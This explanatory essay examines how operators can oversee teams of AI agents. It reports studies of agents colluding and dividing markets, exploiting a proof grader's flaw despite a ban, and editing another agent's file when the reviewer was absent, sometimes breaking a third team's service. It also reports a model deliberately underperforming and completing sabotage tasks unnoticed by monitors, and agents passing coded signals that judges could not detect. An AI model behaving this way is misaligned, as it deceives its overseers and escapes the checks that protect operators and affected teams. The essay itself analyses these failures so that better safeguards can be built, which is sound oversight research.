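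Suppose the coder on the payment page loses 8 points whenever the tester reports a fault, and the tester earns 5 for each report. The coder can offer the tester 6 to keep quiet, which leaves the tester better off by 1 and the coder by 2. If the operator raises the reward to 9, the deal fails, because the coder would have to offer more than 9 to avoid losing 8.

A heavier penalty for the coder makes the supervisor easier to corrupt unless the supervisor's reward for reporting faults rises too. If the coder loses 20 points for a reported fault, it can offer the supervisor up to 20 without ending up worse off, and a reward of 9 no longer protects the operator. Shutting an agent down after a bad review is an extreme penalty of this kind. Fortune (2026) reports on a study suggesting that AI managers may misjudge other agents when a poor review could lead to a shutdown. Critics quoted in Axios'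 *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) attribute the results partly to the experiment's setup.

The reward can also be too high. If the tester earns 9 for reporting a fault and the coder loses 8, the pair gains 1 from each report. The coder can then plant faults for the tester to report, and they can share the gain. Tirole's assumption that the supervisor cannot forge evidence does not rule this out, because the planted faults are real. Idowu and colleagues warn of the same abuse in leniency schemes, where agents could take turns colluding and confessing.

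If agents can pay each other without loss, only a reward of exactly 8 removes the gain from both deals. Suppose instead that only half the value of any payment reaches the other agent. The coder's 8 points are then worth only 4 to the tester, so any reward above 4 prevents silence. The tester would have to give up 16 points to compensate the coder for a planted fault, so any reward below 16 prevents that deal. Any reward between 4 and 16 therefore prevents both deals, so an operator benefits from making it hard for agents to do each other favours.

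### What an agent can win or lose

Agents can reward one another without money. A coder can take over a tedious job for the tester or, as in the experiment with the shared processor, move the tester up a queue. It is less clear what an operator's reward means to an agent that has no bank account and may not exist after the task.

A reward during training changes the model itself, and a penalty likewise changes simple pricing programs that keep learning while they trade. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues in which increasing the penalty for pricing above the market average pushed collusion towards zero.

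A language-model agent's weights usually don't change while it works. Points and fines reach it as text, and how it reacts depends on its training and instructions. In the approval game, even a penalty with an explanation worked well on only one of three models. An operator can also impose practical consequences, such as taking away a tool or excluding an agent from valuable work. These limit what the agent can do even if the threat doesn't influence it. But a developer can slightly alter an excluded model and re-enter it under a new name, and nobody has settled how much change makes it a different agent.

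Tirole's remedy therefore fails if the supervisor values what the other agent can offer more than the operator's reward. It also fails if the supervisor helps the other agent without a bribe, because the operator then has nothing to outbid.

### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule that agents only read with one that has consequences, repeating an earlier market experiment by Lin and colleagues. Two agents run competing firms that each make two products. In every round they choose how much of each to produce, and the price of a product falls as its total supply rises. The agents cannot message each other, but each can still leave one product to its rival and keep the other for itself, which economists call market division.

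Lin and colleagues' published parameters make it possible to calculate what this is worth. If Q is the total supply of a product, its price is

P = 100 − Q/2

Suppose two firms can each make one product for 40 a unit and another for 50, but the product that costs 40 for one firm costs 50 for the other. The middle column below shows the most profitable way to divide the market. The last column shows a division like the one Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on, in which each firm makes about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other.

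| | Competition | Each firm makes only its cheaper product | Each firm makes 80 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of each product | 73.3 | 60 | 85 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 | 57.5 |
| Profit per firm and round | 1,444 | 1,800 | 1,438 |

Perfect market division earns each firm about 356 more per round than competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a sufficient condition for deterring it:

pS ≥ Δπ

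Here Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S is the expected loss from the penalty. If Δπ is 356 and p is 0.5, S must be at least 712. If p falls to 0.1, S must be at least 3,560.

The researchers tested three setups, with 90 runs of each across six pairings of models. The first had no rule against collusion. In the second, each agent's instructions included a written ban. In the third, a program checked the public data after each round for signs of market division, and a second program applied penalties from a published list. A firm first received a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. It could return to good standing through better conduct or, for some penalties, by waiting. The system recorded every step in a log that nobody could edit, and it never altered the quantities the agents chose.

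Enforcement reduced the average collusion rating from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs (45) to 5.6% (5). The written ban produced no reliable improvement.

The rating measures how far the firms specialise and how unequally they share each market, but not prices. By the published thresholds, the division into 80 and 5 would count as severe collusion because it is more than three times as specialised as competition. Yet buyers would pay less than under competition, and the firms would earn slightly less. Lower ratings therefore show that the agents divided the market less, but do not by themselves show that customers were better off. The enforcing program also looked for much the same signs that the researchers used to rate the result, so an agent that learned to avoid those signs would get a lower rating even if it was still colluding.

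The penalties may not be the only cause of the improvement. Under the enforced rules, each agent also received a notice every round with its current status, the penalties it faced and advice on recovering. The agents under the written ban got no such feedback. Adding a group that received the notices without any fines would help separate the effect of the notices from that of the penalties.

Written rules sometimes work, as a prompt against tacit collusion did in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. The difference in results may be partly due to how much agents lose by obeying, though the two studies also used different markets and wording.

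This kind of enforcement fails when collusion doesn't show up in the data the program reads, or when the chance of a penalty is so small that colluding is still worthwhile. The operator also has to know what honest competition would look like. That is easy to calculate for two products with known costs, but nobody has a formula for the payment page.

### Whistleblowers with no power to stop anyone

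The DeepMind mathematics experiment mentioned earlier accidentally tested whether agents would report cheating. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to study how a large group of agents collaborates, and published the result as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, tbreak reports. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026), they gave 100 agents 71 conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and could use a public board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. The researchers told them not to cheat and warned that the system would detect any attempt.

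In the first hour, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found that the grader allowed it to redefine the symbols in a conjecture, which made the conjecture trivial to prove without changing its text. The system put every accepted proof into the library, so agents looking for good techniques found the trick there and copied it. Within 27 minutes, the agents had claimed the remaining 34 problems.

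| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the trick despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Investigated, warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs |

The whistleblowers did much of what a human auditor would do. One examined the library and privately warned three others that the proofs contained no mathematics. Another reproduced the flaw in its own test file, declined to use it, posted a warning and filed a bug report that named the method. Some demanded that the organisers revoke the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems.

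None of this stopped the cheating agents. The complaints went to a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run. According to Pplware's *IA da Google aprendeu a fazer batota ao resolver problemas matemáticos*, the honest agents also had no moderation powers, so they could not remove false proofs from the library. In coalition terms, a cheating agent could win alone once the grader accepted its file, and the whistleblowers were null players, so it made no difference that 24 agents objected and only 14 cheated.

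Some of the protests may have helped the cheats. Each problem went permanently to the first agent with an accepted answer, so an agent that joined the boycott or quit left more problems for the others. The converts also learned from the lack of consequences. One reasoned that the warning in its instructions now looked like a bluff because other agents had cheated and nothing had happened to them, which amounts to p falling to zero in the formula above.

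The reports were at least easy to verify, which removes one of the obstacles Idowu and colleagues list. The operator could have let any complaint freeze the disputed problem while a stricter checker examined the proof. To discourage false alarms, an agent whose complaints repeatedly proved wrong could lose the right to freeze problems. Otherwise, a cheat could use that right to hold up honest work.

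The mathematics agents reported cheating, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in the July incident kept their objections among themselves. One reason may be that the mathematics agents, unlike the others, were rivals, so every false proof took away a problem that an honest agent might have solved. The mathematics agents also believed they could contact the organisers. But the two groups ran on different models, and at least one mathematics agent guessed that the researchers had planted the impossible-looking problems as a test. An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

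DeepMind's researchers argue against relying on repairs to the grader, because agents can find new flaws faster than people can fix them. However, a better grader would have caught this trick. According to *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), the grader combined a list of forbidden keywords, text matching and a check that the file compiled, and did not fully establish that a proof proved the intended statement. The case also shows a weakness in davidad's plan to accept only what a strict checker has verified. Lean checked the proofs correctly, but the software around it let agents change the meaning of what they were proving.

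The researchers prefer institutions with graduated penalties and rules that the agents help to make. The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that the researchers also want open, monitored channels, because agents without legitimate channels tend to build hidden ones. They point out that the library and messages that spread the trick also let other agents discover it. But the library passed on the trick as soon as the grader accepted a file. Holding back new proofs until an auditor had read them would have slowed the spread without closing the library.

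So whistleblowing fails when a report doesn't reach anyone who can act on it in time. Even an attentive organiser would have had less than half an hour to respond.

### When helpful agents go around the reviewer

Separation of duties is supposed to prevent harm without anyone having to report it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) examines what happens when the approver is unavailable. Two agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository, and each can edit only the files it owns. If one needs a change to the other's file, it must ask a reviewer, which approves only changes that harm nobody. At some point the reviewer stops responding. The paper examines whether the agent that owns the file, which can still edit it, makes the change for the other agent without a review.

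The two agents shared no reward, nobody told them to help each other, and the owner never needed a favour in return. Even so, across four models, the owner did at least one favour in 59% of runs on small artificial repositories and in 95% of runs on tasks adapted from real projects. Agents seldom refused outright. In the artificial repositories, just over half of the favours came from owners that had not been asked directly but had read a message meant for the reviewer and made the change themselves.

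Some of the artificial tasks were designed so that the obvious change would break a service belonging to a third team outside the conversation, although a safe alternative always existed. In those tasks, 44% of the favours did damage. The rate ranged from almost zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to as much as 75% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

This only partly fits the definition of collusion used here, because the agents departed from the operator's procedure together but only one of them gained. The result for the absent team is the same, and Tirole's remedy hardly applies, because nobody offered the owner anything. Owners helped less often when helping used up a larger share of their turns. With GPT-6-Luna, owners that had 15 turns for each task did favours in 86% of tasks, those with 8 turns did so in 43%, and those with 4 turns never did. Four turns were usually enough to help, since owners with that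 limit managed it in 87% of tasks when the researchers told them to.

The wording of the rule also mattered. Choudhury and colleagues told GPT-6-Luna agents to send their requests only to the reviewer. Direct requests stopped, but owners still saw the messages in the shared channel and did favours in 61% of tasks. When agents were told to edit only what their own task required, favours stopped completely. Like the written ban in the market experiment, this rule existed only in the agents' instructions, yet the agents obeyed it. An owner loses nothing by following it, because its own task doesn't depend on the favour, whereas a firm that obeys a ban on dividing the market may lose profit.

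Because of this obedience, no task that depended on a change to another agent's file succeeded while the reviewer was away. Removing the shared channel solved less of the problem. It cut favours to 20% of tasks and ended the unrequested ones, but a third of the remaining favours on trap tasks did damage.

An operator might prefer to keep the help and reduce the harm. Penalising harmful favours lowered their share on trap tasks from 44% to 24%, though the agents also helped somewhat less. Showing the agents what their earlier changes had broken lowered the share to between 21% and 26%, and they helped slightly more often than before. Both measures reduce the harm from the missing review, but the owner still acts without approval.

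The owner in these experiments always had permission to change its own file, and no agent broke into anything. The minimal winning coalition for that change therefore had one member, and the reviewer's role existed only in the instructions. The operator could require the reviewer's approval before any edit takes effect, as GitHub can for a change to a shared project. The coalition would then need both the owner and the reviewer, so a helpful owner could no longer bypass the review.

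Work would still stop whenever the reviewer was away. If a reviewer is unavailable 10% of the time, adding a second reviewer with independent absences reduces the share of blocked changes to 1%, provided either can approve a change. But an agent can then submit a bad change to both. If each reviewer would approve it one time in ten, independently of the other, it gets through 19% of the time. Requiring both approvals reduces that to 1%, but then 19% of changes are blocked because at least one reviewer is away. The operator has to decide whether blocked work or bad changes would do more harm.

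Separation of duties therefore fails when one agent has the permissions to complete the act and the only safeguard is an instruction to wait. The experiment is less informative about reviewers that are available, because the researchers counted favours only on tasks where they had made the reviewer unavailable.

### How many agents can a supervisor watch?

Even when a reviewer is available, there may be too many agents to watch. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) uses an economic model, not tests on agents, to work out how large a team an operator should use and how strongly it should reward the members. In the model, the operator cannot see each agent's effort, only a measure of the team's total output that contains random error. It pays each agent a fixed amount plus a bonus of b for every unit of measured output.

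A stronger bonus encourages more effort, but it also makes the agents' pay depend more on the random error. Ray assumes that agents dislike this risk and that the operator has to compensate them for it. With n identical agents, the best bonus is

b = q / (1 + r c G(n) σ²)

where q is the value of a unit of output, r is the agents' dislike of risk and c is the cost of effort. The error has variance G(n)σ², and G grows faster than the team does, so each new agent makes the measure worse by more than the last one did.

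When measurement gets less reliable, the operator could weaken the bonus or shrink the team. Ray finds that the best response always includes shrinking the team, which lessens the need to change the bonus. If G(n) is a power of n, the bonus should not change at all.

Let G(n) = n², q = 1 and r c σ² = 0.01. The best team has ten agents, with a bonus of 1/(1 + 0.01 × 100) = 0.5. If the error variance quadruples, the best team has five agents, and the bonus is again 1/(1 + 0.04 × 25) = 0.5. An operator that kept all ten agents would have to cut the bonus to 0.2, and each agent would put in less than half as much effort.

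This gives operators a reason unrelated to collusion to keep teams small. It conflicts with Drexler's advice to use many agents, but Drexler and Ray are solving different problems. Drexler adds agents whose objections can stop a bad answer, while Ray's agents all contribute to an output that the operator has trouble measuring.

The assumption about risk is the least certain part of the model. Ray suggests that an agent might avoid variable pay because a very low payment could exhaust its budget and force it to shut down. That could apply to agents that buy their own computing time, but it is doubtful for a coder and a tester that are never paid. A supervisor would first have to find out whether those two respond to a bonus.

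In an extension of the model, a supervising agent spends resources to make the measure more accurate. Ray shows that matching the best supervisors with the best workers is efficient. But if the best supervisor and the best worker are copies of the same AI model, following this advice would remove the variety that Drexler wanted.

The supervisor also receives a bonus based on the team's measured output. The best size for this bonus is b√(n/2), so with eight workers it is twice each worker's bonus. The supervisor can reduce the error in the measure, but in Ray's basic model it cannot falsify the result or make a deal with the workers. If it could overstate the output, it and every agent it supervises would gain. A tester that earned a bonus for each completed change to the payment page would be in that position.

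## Overseeing several agents compared with overseeing one

Supervision gets harder as a team grows, so an operator might do better to give the whole task to one agent and watch it closely. For the payment page, that agent would plan, write, test and release the change.

| | One agent | Planner, coder, tester and deployer |
|---|---|---|
| What an overseer can read | One record of reasoning and actions | Four records, and the messages between agents |
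| What must fail before a harmful change goes live | The agent and its monitor | Every agent whose permission the change needs, and their monitor |
| Who is answerable | The operator; one agent made every decision | The operator; each agent made part of the decision |
| How failures spread | An early mistake can affect every later step | A mistake can travel with the work, and copies can repeat it |
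| What the work costs | One agent's running costs and one record to check | More text, more handovers and more records to check |

The operator answers to its customers in both arrangements, since an agent can't pay a fine or appear in court. The arrangements differ in how easily the operator can find out what went wrong. Suppose the planner leaves out the rule against charging a customer twice. The coder follows the specification, the tester checks the code against it, and the deployer releases an approved change. Some customers are then charged twice, although three of the four agents did what the operator asked. The operator has to compare several records to find the omission, whereas a single agent would have left one record to read from start to finish. However, the planner's specification is written evidence of the mistake, and separate logins show which agent did what.

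Handovers between agents also cause mistakes. If each of three handovers loses an important detail 5% of the time, about 14% of changes (1 − 0.95³) lose at least one. A single agent avoids these losses, but no other agent is there to notice when it misunderstands the request.

### The case for one agent

The overseer of a single agent doesn't have to check for collusion between agents, such as innocent-looking messages that together amount to a deal, or a testing agent approving another agent's change as a favour.

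This advantage shrinks when another AI model does the monitoring. People can't read every step of a long task, so operators often have a model read the record, and that model could collude with the agent. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that a monitor is useful only if it doesn't collude with the model it watches. An operator avoids this problem completely only if the monitor is a person or a program too simple to collude.

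Yudkowsky's argument for a single system concerns an AI far more powerful than a coding agent. He imagines a system that designs nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) for one specific purpose. It would think only about that technology and its use. People would monitor its thinking with whatever imperfect means they had of seeing inside it, and an alarm would go off if it thought about AI design, its programmers or any other minds.

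He would then shut down the whole line of research. If he stopped only the offending train of thought and carried on, another such train of thought would eventually escape detection. If the alarm has a 95% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of twenty escapes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Such an alarm needs a clear line between normal and abnormal thoughts. AI systems that check one another for deception have no such line, because their work requires them to think about other minds, opponents and lies. Yudkowsky therefore considers the narrow system much safer than a team of AI systems that monitor one another, although he expects either to end in disaster.

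One participant in the exchange doubted that anyone could design the necessary technology without thinking about minds. Even an agent building a payment page has to consider what customers will misunderstand and what a thief might try, so an alarm triggered by thoughts about minds would go off constantly.

Drexler suggests asking whether two approaches compete before asking which is better. He thinks checks among several systems complement efforts to make each one trustworthy. An operator could divide a task among agents and also use Yudkowsky's alarm on at least some of them. A deployment agent that copies approved files to a server has no reason to think about what the testing agent believes, so the alarm could monitor it. Testers and critics would need other checks because suspicion is part of their work.

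### How far written reasoning can be trusted

An alarm of this kind needs some access to what a model is thinking. The easiest source is the chain of thought, the text that a model writes as it works through a problem. Davies and Bearman identify five conditions for relying on it:

- The model writes its reasoning down, and needs to do so for hard problems.
- People can read the text.
- The text reflects the computation that produced the answer.
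- A monitor that reads it catches harmful behaviour.
- Reading it reveals more than watching the model's actions alone.

Recent models have weakened several of these conditions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it deliberately underperformed on evaluations without being detected. It also completed some sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, so it thinks the risk of evasion may apply mainly to tasks that require little reasoning.

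Those tests show what Astra can do when someone wants it to hide, not whether it would hide on its own initiative. But *Astra is hard to monitor* also quotes OpenAI's system card, the company's longer report on the model, which lists lower scores on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests as well. According to Davies and Bearman, the card also describes the set of tasks that Astra can complete without any chain of thought as "greatly expanded".

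A model's safety record is also harder to interpret when the model is less readable. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, and its other tests also suggest this. But the flags include only misbehaviour that the monitor noticed. If both models misbehaved equally often, and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's cases but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would still receive half as many flags.

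The evidence from other developers is mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models. Its reasoning remained legible, however, and once the researchers adjusted for length, they found that Argon had no more control over its reasoning than a predecessor did. Anthropic saw slightly more control over reasoning in Claude Mythos 5.1, but its scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving in its more powerful models. These results come mostly from the developers' own private tests, which differ too much for a fair comparison. Davies and Bearman therefore want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw chains of thought and to relevant details of how the models work.

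An operator can also damage this evidence by penalising particular content in the chain of thought during training, which can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. OpenAI regards training for good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which takes significant computing power, and says that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

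### What dividing a task brings into the open

An agent that both plans and codes doesn't have to communicate its plan, and a model like Astra may not need to write it down, but a separate planner has to tell the coder what to do. Drexler expected tasks that require communication between AI components to expose information, and thought designers might use that communication to make the information easier for people to interpret. As models reason more without text, the messages between agents may become more valuable to an overseer.

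A message shows what the planner wants done, but not necessarily why. It may also be hard to read. Davies and Bearman report that when OpenAI published excerpts of sub-agents' reasoning from another case of misaligned behaviour, it added what it called "plain-language interpretations". They presume that readers would have struggled with the originals.

A monitor has more chances to notice a plot when several agents take part. Suppose it recognises a harmful plan in an agent's reasoning 40% of the time, so a single agent escapes notice 60% of the time. If the coder, the tester and the deployer must all take part, and the monitor's chances of catching each one are independent, all three escape notice only 0.6³, or about 22%, of the time. If the agents are copies that hide their plans in the same way, the figure returns to 60%.

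An honest agent can help even when the monitor detects nothing. For example, a tester with a veto can block a harmful change and send the coder's request to the overseer as evidence. The overseer can then act on that message without judging what any agent was thinking.

Hammond and colleagues argue that groups of agents bring risks that tests of single agents miss. The discussion groups described earlier support this, since they did worse than a single agent that had all the facts. Collusion is an even clearer case because it can't occur in a test with only one agent.

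An operator who divides a task therefore has to test the team as well as its members. With three models, there are three single agents to test, but 3⁴ = 81 possible teams if each of the four roles can use any model. A team that passes may still change as its members learn from working together, as the pairs in the approval game did.

### Reading collusion from activations

An overseer can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tested whether these numbers reveal collusion. In their training scenarios, a committee of four agents discusses two options and votes. In half of the runs, two of the agents first agree in a private chat to steer the vote towards one option and to hide their cooperation.

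The researchers recorded each agent's activations at the end of its public messages. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish colluders from honest agents. The probe consists of a list of weights, d. For an agent with activations z, the suspicion score is

s = z · d

This means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.

One agent's score is hard to interpret without the others. In an invented example, honest agents score about 0 on routine subjects and about 2 when discussing a crime. If four agents all score 2, their scores reflect only the subject. Scores of 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 0 suggest that two agents are colluding, even though neither scores as high as the honest agents discussing a crime. One detector subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which gives 0 for the honest group and 1.5 for the other.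 Another detector measures how similar the agents' activations are instead of using their scores.

The overseer also doesn't know in advance which agents are colluding. Four agents form six possible pairs, so if two of them are colluding, an overseer who can monitor only two agents, chosen at random, has a one in six chance of watching both colluders. If larger groups may also collude, there are 11 possible groups among four agents and 247 among eight.

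The table shows the best AUROC among five detectors. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random collusive run higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Test | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee votes, on subjects left out of training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
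| Secret signals in blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Approval game | 0.73 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The blackjack result is the most impressive. One player counts the cards and passes the count to a partner through ordinary-sounding table talk, using a code the agents invented beforehand. AI judges that read only the conversations could not tell these games from honest ones without examples of such codes. When given examples from the probe's training scenarios instead, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 collusive games.

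These figures overstate how well the method would work for an operator, who has to choose a detector before knowing which one will work. For Qwen3, measuring the similarity of the agents' activations worked perfectly on blackjack but scored 0.48 on the new kinds of task. Rose and colleagues think no single detector is likely to be best for every kind of collusion. They also kept only runs in which both colluders had clearly coordinated and carried out their plan, so the evaluation left out the less clear cases an operator would meet in practice.

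Collusion was harder to detect in the approval game because nobody had told the agents to collude. Three of the five detectors did no better than chance. The probe may partly have learned to recognise agents that have been told to collude. The test was also imperfect because it counted a round as collusive if even one agent wrongly accepted its partner's work, which need not involve any coordination.

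Claude Sonnet 5 found agents reasoning about collusion in only 2 of the 229 rounds that counted as collusive. However, in the runs that Shi and colleagues released, nearly every agent running on another Qwen model wrote a reflection loosening the rule before it first accepted work unread. An overseer who looks for agents' excuses for loosening a rule may therefore catch behaviour that a search for talk of collusion would miss.

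The detectors need the activations of every agent in the team. A company can get these if it runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Otherwise it has to rely on the models' providers. The company also needs a separate probe for each model. Following Drexler's advice to mix models from several developers may make collusion harder, but it may also leave nobody with access to every agent's activations.

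Agents may also adapt to the monitoring. Rose and colleagues cite later work in which colluders knew about the probes. The probes still tended to score colluders higher than honest agents, but sometimes caught far fewer colluders at a fixed alarm threshold.

### False alarms in a large group

A detector with a high AUROC can still be hard to use. On the new kinds of task, the best detector caught only 38% of collusive runs when Rose and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of honest runs raised an alarm.

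Suppose an overseer checks each of 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in July. If nearly all of them are honest and each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, every round of checks produces about

1,200 × 0.01 = 12

false alarms. Hourly checks would produce 288 a day. If a person needs half an hour to dismiss each one, that is 144 hours of work, or 18 people on eight-hour shifts. With a single agent, hourly checks would produce a false alarm about once every four days.

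The comparison is a little unfair to large groups, since 1,200 agents also do more work than one. An operator running 1,200 unrelated agents would get the same 12 false alarms. Checking for collusion, however, adds work that unrelated agents would not require. There are 719,400 pairs among 1,200 agents, so testing every pair with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 7,200 pairs in each round.

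At the same threshold, the detector catches only 38% of plots. Suppose the 1,200 agents work in 300 teams of four, and three of the teams are colluding. A round of checks would find about one colluding team and wrongly flag about three honest ones. The overseer would have to investigate four teams to find one real case, and would still miss the other two.

Detection also became less reliable as teams grew. With eight Qwen3 agents, two of them colluding, the best detection score on the new kinds of task was 0.64, compared with 0.88 for teams of four. The blackjack signals remained almost perfectly detectable. Rose and colleagues did not test larger teams.

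An overseer can limit false alarms by accumulating evidence over several rounds. The overseer starts with a score, W, of 1 and after each round multiplies it by a number that measures how strongly the latest evidence points to collusion. This number must average no more than 1 when nobody is colluding. The overseer raises the alarm when W reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate they will tolerate. Ville's inequality guarantees that if nobody is colluding, the probability of W ever reaching that level is at most α, however many rounds the agents work.

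For α = 1%, the threshold is 100. If collusion doubles W in each round, the alarm goes off after seven rounds, when W reaches 128. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 1,200 agents at or below 1%, the overseer could set α for each agent at 1 in 120,000. The threshold rises to 120,000, but W passes it after 17 rounds (2¹⁷ = 131,072), only ten more than with one agent.

That delay matters when harm happens quickly. The cheats in DeepMind's mathematics experiment needed only 27 minutes, less than the time between hourly checks. Collusion also may not produce such steady evidence, and Rose and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a large scale.

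### What 45 coordinated agents found

Operators accept the extra work of overseeing a team because teams can produce more. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and told them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code without communicating. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

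| | Coordinated agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Text used, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 102,000 | About 310,000 |

By these totals, the coordinated agents were about three times as efficient. But roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the core code, and the independent agents had been told to search the core code. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the two methods were about equally efficient. Much of the coordinated agents' advantage therefore came from being free to choose where to search, and an operator could give independent agents that freedom too.

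The choice of model also mattered a great deal. A coordinated team running on Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so the coordinated team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Even copies of the same model found different flaws when they worked apart with different assignments. An operator who wants a second opinion on a team's work could therefore keep some agents off the team's forum and tell them which parts to examine.

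Neither arrangement had a single agent doing all the work, and the experiment measured output, not honesty. The task also suited a large team because the agents did not depend on one another, so if one missed a flaw, the others could carry on unaffected. The agents that build the payment page depend on each other at every step, and Anthropic found coordination much harder in software projects of that kind.

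The volume of text makes oversight difficult in both arrangements. The coordinated agents used about 20 million words, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,350 hours to read them, compared with 325 hours for the independent agents' text. An operator who wants all of it checked must give the reading to more AI agents, which then need oversight too.

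For security flaws, the operator can avoid most of that reading by testing each reported flaw directly. A false report fails the test even if every agent on the forum has approved it. But testing does not reveal flaws that agents found and did not report, so the operator still has a reason to examine their records or run a separate search.
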